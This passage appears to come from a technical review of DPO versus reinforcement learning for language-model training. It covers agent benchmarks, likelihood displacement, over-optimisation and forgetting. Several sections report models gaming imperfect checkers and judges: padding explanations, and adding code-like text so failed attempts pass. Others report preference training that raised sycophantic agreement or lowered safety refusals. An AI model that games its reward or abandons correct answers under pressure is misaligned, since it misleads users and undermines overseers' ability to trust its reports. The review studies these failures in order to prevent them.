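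DPO can improve tool use even without preference pairs about tools. Neither the preference data nor the reinforcement learning prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct included a tool-use set. DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 3.0 points on SimpleQA, where it could search the web, and by 5.7 on LitQA2, where it searched scientific papers. Reinforcement learning then lowered the SimpleQA score by 0.6 points and raised the LitQA2 score by 2.3. On the 7-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the LitQA2 score by 5.3 points, but reinforcement learning then lowered it by 5.1. LitQA2 has only 75 questions, so its results are noisy.

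### Comparing whole attempts: OffSeeker

Deep research agents answer questions that require many web searches. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, trained one from Qwen3-8B without any web searches during training:

1. They generated 66,000 difficult questions and collected 33,000 successful attempts from stronger models for SFT.
2. The SFT model made several attempts at each question chosen for preference training.
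3. A language model scored the attempts for logic, factual correctness and overall quality.
4. They paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, and kept a pair only if the chosen attempt had the higher score. This gave about 21,000 pairs.
5. They trained the SFT model on these pairs with DPO.

The table compares the result with agents that other teams trained using online reinforcement learning. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of very hard questions, and the other benchmarks mainly test web research.

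| Agent | Training | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | HLE | XBench | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker, 8B | SFT | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| OffSeeker, 8B | SFT + DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 49.0 | 61.7 |
| WebExplorer, 8B | With online RL | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
| DeepDive, 9B | SFT | – | 15.7 | 5.6 | – | 35.0 | – |
| DeepDive, 9B | With online RL | – | 15.1 | 6.3 | – | 38.0 | – |
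| WebSailor-v2, 30B | SFT | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 23.9 | – | – |
| WebSailor-v2, 30B | With online RL | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 | 30.6 | – | – |

DPO improved OffSeeker on every benchmark, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The final model beat WebExplorer on three benchmarks and lost on the other three.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that online reinforcement learning isn't necessary for a strong research agent. Their results support this for models of about OffSeeker's size, but most of OffSeeker's performance came from SFT. Before DPO, it scored 24.2 on BrowseComp-ZH, close to the 25.5 of WebSailor-32B, an older and larger agent trained with online reinforcement learning.

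The comparison is weak evidence on whether DPO could replace reinforcement learning, because each team used its own training data. Reinforcement learning raised WebSailor-v2's scores by 6.7 to 15.8 points but changed DeepDive's by −0.6 to +3.0. OffSeeker's gains from DPO are closer to DeepDive's gains from reinforcement learning than to WebSailor-v2's. A fair test would train one copy of the OffSeeker SFT model with DPO and another with reinforcement learning.

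Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter SFT model, mainly to measure the cost. Fifty steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They put OffSeeker's search cost during training at zero, but this excludes the searches needed to create the data. Each question supplies at most four preference pairs, so 21,000 pairs require at least 5,250 questions and 21,000 attempts. Later developers save the most because they can reuse the released data.

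### Comparing single actions: Agentic-DPO

Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, avoid some of the problems with whole attempts by comparing only the next action. They begin with successful attempts by an expert, such as a stronger model, and first train the student model on them with SFT. Each round then works as follows:

1. Take a state from an expert attempt, which includes the conversation so far and the available tools.
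2. Sample four possible next actions from the student, without carrying them out.
3. Discard actions that a program cannot read or that amount to the expert's own choice.
4. Pair the expert's action with the remaining action that the student considers most likely. If none remains, skip the state.
5. Train on these pairs with a DPO loss and an added SFT term.

Both actions start from the same state, so the pair shows which decision to change. Each decision also appears in several formats, such as different ways of writing a tool call, so that the student learns the decision instead of the wording.

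Chen and Yuille call the method offline because it never runs the agent's environment. The states and chosen actions stay fixed, but the rejected actions come from a recent version of the student, and the researchers refresh them up to five times.

They compared it with GRPO on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. StableToolBench tests tool use, τ-bench retail simulates long customer-service conversations, and Mind2Web tests actions on websites. ETO applies DPO to whole attempts. The ranges are standard deviations over three runs.

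| Training | StableToolBench | τ-bench retail | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.5% | 21.7% ± 2.2 | 45.6% |
| SFT with several formats | 92.2% | 23.8% ± 4.2 | 52.4% |
| ETO | 92.5% | 20.9% ± 11.8 | 56.8% |
| GRPO | 88.6% | 40.0% ± 2.5 | – |
| Agentic-DPO | 94.1% | 41.4% ± 3.5 | 64.4% |

On τ-bench, Agentic-DPO and GRPO both scored nearly twice as high as SFT, and the difference between the two is well within the noise. An Agentic-DPO training step took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, and a GRPO step took 13.6 times as long as an SFT step. The total time saved also depends on how many steps each method needs.

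ETO's result on τ-bench illustrates the risk of comparing whole attempts. Its average score was slightly below SFT's, and its scores varied far more between runs than any other method's.

The StableToolBench results are weaker evidence that DPO beats reinforcement learning. SFT with several formats already beat GRPO there, so formatting explains most of Agentic-DPO's advantage. GRPO also used groups of only four answers, which were often all right or all wrong. At a success rate of 88.6%, only 38% of such groups would contain both.

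It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from comparing actions. Chen and Yuille show that at the start of training, the DPO loss pushes the policy in the same direction as SFT, with a weight of $\beta/2$. They set $\beta$ to 0.008 and gave the SFT term a weight of 0.5, so the DPO term initially contributes less than 1% of the combined gradient. That analysis assumes randomly drawn student actions, and the comparison can matter more later, as the SFT gradient shrinks. But the method skips states where the student no longer makes mistakes, so part of the gain may come from extra imitation at the remaining states.

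Removing the SFT term lowered a 2-billion-parameter model's score on StableToolBench from 90.9% to 72.5%, below the 83.4% from SFT with several formats. SFT on only the states where the student disagrees with the expert would show how much the comparison itself contributes.

The method also cannot teach the student to recover from situations the expert never reached. If the student has a 5% chance of leaving familiar states at each step, it will do so at least once in 64% of 20-step tasks. Online reinforcement learning can train the student in those unfamiliar states. Chen and Yuille therefore recommend their method mainly when the expert attempts cover the important decisions.

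### How strong is the reinforcement learning baseline?

Matching GRPO is a weaker result if another method works better than GRPO. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that SFT did best on tasks like those in training. GRPO had a modest advantage on other datasets, and SFT followed by GRPO was rarely best. The study has no DPO results, but it shows that adding reinforcement learning doesn't always help an agent.

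*Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* reports the other direct comparison on an agent task. DPO did slightly better than GRPO, leaving 166 instructions unsolved compared with GRPO's 175, but both success rates were low.

### When the gains are fragile

In *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026), DPO did not reliably improve cooperation between agents. In the task, three "directors" each see one side of a Lego structure and tell a "builder" which block to place or remove. A program can measure progress by counting correctly placed blocks.

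The researchers collected 6,201 preference pairs from games between copies of GPT-4.1-mini. In each pair, the chosen message was the instruction the builder followed, and the rejected one was a weaker message from the same turn. They then used SFT, DPO and IPO to train smaller open models as directors.

SFT often made the directors slightly worse at the task. DPO made up the lost performance in some settings with GPT-4.1-mini as the builder, especially when the prompt asked the builder to consider what the directors meant. With the stronger GPT-5.4-mini as the builder, most effects were within the margin of error, and VanderHoeven and colleagues call DPO's gains fragile.

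The training did make the directors' descriptions more accurate. In a sample of ten games, GPT-5.4-mini judged 54% of the details correct for the original Qwen3.5-9B, 77% after SFT and 75% after DPO. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the figures were 57%, 85% and 88%. DPO therefore added little accuracy beyond SFT, and more accurate descriptions did not reliably lead to better structures.

The preference pairs may be part of the reason, because their labels depend on which instruction one builder followed, and the benefit was smaller with a different builder. The researchers could have used reinforcement learning to reward progress on the structure itself, but they judged that this would take too many resources. They also expected the reward to be hard to learn from, because it arrives only after several messages and a move by the builder.

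## What unwanted changes does each method bring?

DPO can make good answers less likely and can teach a model the habits of the models that wrote its preference pairs. Better preference data prevents much of this. A model trained with reinforcement learning can learn to exploit errors in the reward model or checker, though better scoring reduces this. Reinforcement learning can also do too little to reinforce rare correct answers, which is a result of the training method itself. Both methods can make a model worse if training goes on too long, and both can damage earlier abilities, although training on fresh answers from the model usually damages them less.

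### When both answers become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two answers' changes in log-probability, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the chosen answers' probability during such training "likelihood displacement". This is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, but the probability can also move to answers that mean the opposite.

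They showed this by training on a single pair of one-word answers. The prompt gave a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Other words that became more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
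| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Only other forms of "yes" |

This happens because of how a model scores words. It multiplies each word's output vector by an internal vector for the prompt to get the word's score. Training on a pair moves the internal vector in the direction of the chosen word's output vector minus the rejected word's. If the two words are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and a third word may match the remainder better than the chosen word does.

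Suppose "No" has the vector (1, 0), "Never" (1, 1) and "Yes" (−1, −1). "No" minus "Never" is (0, −1), which matches "Yes" best. If the three words start with probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, moving the internal vector four units in this direction changes them to 24%, 0.05% and 76%. The DPO loss has fallen because "No" is now about 460 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, but the model usually answers "Yes".

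For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. The score is

$$\langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

One study trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The chosen answers' probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in those with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the fall.

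### Training to refuse that lowered refusals

Razin and colleagues then used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a refusal counted as better than an answer that complied. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model picked the better one. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals.

Training lowered the models' refusal rates, the opposite of the intended effect. On the training requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on new requests. Sampling both answers from the starting model therefore does not prevent the problem.

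Filtering the data prevented the fall in refusal rates. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but when they kept more, refusal rates fell again. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

The filter mostly removed pairs in which both answers were refusals or both were compliant, which suggests a simpler rule of pairing each refusal with a compliant answer. The loss makes displacement possible, but in this case the choice of pairs determined whether displacement was harmful.

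### A trait that no single pair shows

DPO can also teach a model a habit that none of the training answers openly displays. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. The researchers used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, challenged each answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?", and measured how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

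For Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, the rate was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after reinforcement learning. Yet the preference data seemed neutral. Only 4% of it had more than one exchange, and a search found just 11 conversations in which the user corrected a fact, none of which showed sycophantic agreement. A language-model judge found agreement with the user's views in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones.

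The difference came largely from which models wrote the answers. About half the preference pairs were delta pairs, in which Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. For most of the others, GPT-4.1 ranked answers from a pool of 23 models. Blank and colleagues trained on each kind separately.

| Training after the original SFT | Rate of sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
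| None | 12.5% |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3% |
| DPO on judge-ranked pairs | 21.1% |
| DPO on all pairs | 31.6% |
| DPO on pairs from the large and small models | 38.1% |
| DPO on those pairs with the labels swapped | 0.6% |

Swapping the labels lowered the model's accuracy on the full question set from 56% to 39%, so it is not a practical remedy. Part of that fall came from wordy answers that reached the length limit before naming an option.

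Qwen3 32B itself switched 13.6% of the time, and Qwen3 0.6B switched 0.6% of the time. The trained model switched 38.1% of the time, far more often than the model whose answers it learned to prefer. Similarly, DPO on section headings produced far more headings than the chosen answers had. Blank and colleagues argue that DPO learns the ratio between the rates of the two models that wrote the answers. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of this ratio explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy.

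The ratio cannot be the whole explanation. Qwen3 14B was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B (5.3% against 6.7%), but training a model to prefer Qwen3 14B's answers still raised the sycophancy rate to 24.5%. Some other difference between larger and smaller models probably contributes.

The increase also appeared only when the user objected without naming another answer. When the user insisted on a particular wrong option, the model switched 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO.

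Blank and colleagues deleted up to 60,000 pairs that seemed, from the model's internal activity, to be linked to sycophancy, but this did little to reduce it. The signal was spread throughout the data, and training on a random 75,000 of the large-and-small-model pairs was enough to produce a sycophancy rate of 31.1%. Changing the loss did not help either, as six alternatives, including KTO, IPO and SimPO, gave rates between 32.4% and 44.5%.

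Taking answers from many models and having a judge rank them worked better. DPO on Tülu 3's judge-ranked pairs lowered the sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%, but the rate rose to 27.0% when Blank and colleagues replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B. Olmo 3's judge-ranked pairs still increased sycophancy, so developers should test for it after training on either kind of data. Dropping the delta pairs may also reduce performance somewhat, since the Olmo 3 developers got better results from combining the two kinds.

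### Too much training on learned preferences

Over-optimisation means improving the training signal so much that the answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, used them to label pairs, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. When they used PPO to train a policy against a smaller model, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

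Let $d$ be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The gain in the true score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. The true score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to its starting level when $d$ is $e$ times as large. At that point, the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Larger reward models and more labels gave better true scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

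DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but too much optimisation can still make the model's outputs worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, win rates rose and then fell, and the formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well. With a weak constraint on drift, most runs performed best after training on only a quarter of the data.

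Win rates rose at first even as the chosen answers became less likely, which confirms that this drop in likelihood, called likelihood displacement, can be harmless. Win rates later fell, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that the DPO loss does not constrain answers outside the preference pairs.

Neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking pairs showed when to stop training. A developer therefore needs to judge new answers generated at several points in training. IPO kept the policy closer to the reference model than DPO did, and the largest model showed little or no over-optimisation when trained with IPO.

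A more recent remedy is to combine several DPO policies, as Barla and colleagues do. The exact form of their method rejects more sampled answers when the policies disagree, so generating an answer can take longer. More or better labels can delay over-optimisation, but a developer still has to limit how far training goes.

### Gaming a checker

Replacing a reward model with a checker doesn't remove the problem if the checker has gaps. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where they could compute the true quality of every answer. A program allows or blocks requests according to fixed rules, and a 4-billion-parameter language model must explain each decision by naming the features that determined it. The true score is high only if the model names those features and leaves out the rest.

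They trained the model with a method similar to GRPO, using different checkers to provide the reward.

| What the checker rewards | Checker's final score | True final score |
|---|---|---|
| The true score | Same as the true score | 0.871 |
| Naming enough features to determine the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Naming the necessary features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Stating the right decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |

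The true score before training was 0.731, so all three incomplete checkers made the model slightly worse. The second and third led it to pad its explanations. In one late example, it named all three features that mattered and five that didn't, which gives a true score of about 0.55.

The fourth checker failed for another reason. The model already stated the right decision almost every time, so the scores within nearly every group were identical, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

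Arunkumar and colleagues could predict these problems before training by giving each checker pairs of explanations of known quality. The checker in the second row preferred the worse explanation 20.8% of the time. Checkers with random errors weakened learning but did not lead to padding, because the policy had no consistent mistake to exploit. In all ten repeats with other models and settings, training on the second-row checker gave a lower true score than training on the exact one. The size of the difference varied, and it was clear in seven repeats.

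Models can also exploit stronger judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language models scored medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time. When it was the judge, the scores it gave rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. A judge with 92% agreement reduced the exploitation but did not end it.

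An agent trained in *Gaia2* (2026) learned to add increasingly complex code-like text to its actions, which led the judge to accept failed attempts. Adding a check on the style of the agent's output stopped this.

For mathematics, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers often reject correct answers, while language-model checkers make fewer mistakes on ordinary answers but are easier to game. It recommends using rules where they are reliable and combining the two elsewhere. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) suggests attacking a checker with automatically generated inputs before training. This could expose, for example, a code checker that accepts printed output as proof that a program works.

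Reinforcement learning finds these errors because it keeps searching for answers that score well. But the same kind of training improved the model when Arunkumar and colleagues used the exact score, so more accurate scoring can fix this problem.

### Losing earlier abilities

Training on one task can make a model worse at others. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared SFT and GRPO on three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). They trained the SFT models on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows changes in percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A negative loss means other abilities improved slightly.

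| Task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. SFT on the model's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting when Chen and colleagues collected those answers only once. When they sampled new answers before each pass, SFT did about as well on the task with little or no forgetting. Sampling fresh answers therefore seems to be the main protection. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also found more forgetting with SFT on a fixed set of answers than with on-policy training.

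Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) suggest in *RL's Razor* that on-policy training forgets less because it changes the model less. Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 30% and 10%, and is wrong the rest of the time. The closest policy that is always right gives them 75% and 25%, with a KL divergence of 0.92 from the starting model. SFT on only the rarer answer would give a divergence of 2.30. *RL's Razor* proves that, under ideal conditions and with right-or-wrong rewards, on-policy reinforcement learning reaches the closest policy.

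In their language-model experiments, the KL divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small test with images of digits, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its labels required the smallest possible change, so well-chosen data can also protect earlier abilities. However, the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

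Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry questions with a form of SimPO, a relative of DPO, using correct and incorrect answers from outside the model. This caused about as much forgetting as SFT, whereas two on-policy methods caused much less. Lowering the probability of wrong answers was therefore not enough to prevent forgetting, since SimPO does this. It was also not necessary, since one of the on-policy methods only trained the model to imitate its own correct answers.

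This result may not apply fully to DPO, because SimPO, unlike DPO, has no reference model. *MetaGDPO* (2025) argues that the reference model in a group version of DPO reduces forgetting compared with SFT.

Fresh answers don't always prevent unwanted changes either. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO on chat alone made the model worse at mathematics, but training on chat and mathematics together did not. Mixing prompts from different tasks can therefore help prevent such losses.

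### Losing variety

In the example with two correct answers, the ideal policy keeps the common answer three times as likely as the other. GRPO often makes that ratio larger, as it did in the theorem-proving experiments by He and colleagues.

This matters to a developer who can check many attempts. If a model has a 1 in 512 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 512 attempts. Raising the chance per attempt by a fifth increases the chance over 512 attempts to 70%, while cutting it to a tenth of its original value lowers the chance over 512 attempts to 10%. A model can therefore do better on its first attempt but worse over several hundred.

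He and colleagues' best version mainly reduces the reward for common correct answers and adds a second pass over each batch. Each change also worked on its own. The second pass helps because the first has already raised the probability of common answers as far as GRPO's clipping allows, so the second can do more to raise the probability of rare ones.

Each change roughly doubled standard GRPO's gain over the untrained model, from 153 theorems to 316 with the changed reward and 301 with the second pass. Both runs also used a stronger KL penalty, which did not improve results much by itself. Every run used the same theorems and an exact checker, so the narrowing came from the training method, not from poor data.

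DPO can also reduce variety, but the results for Olmo 3 Think show that less variety does not always mean fewer solved problems.
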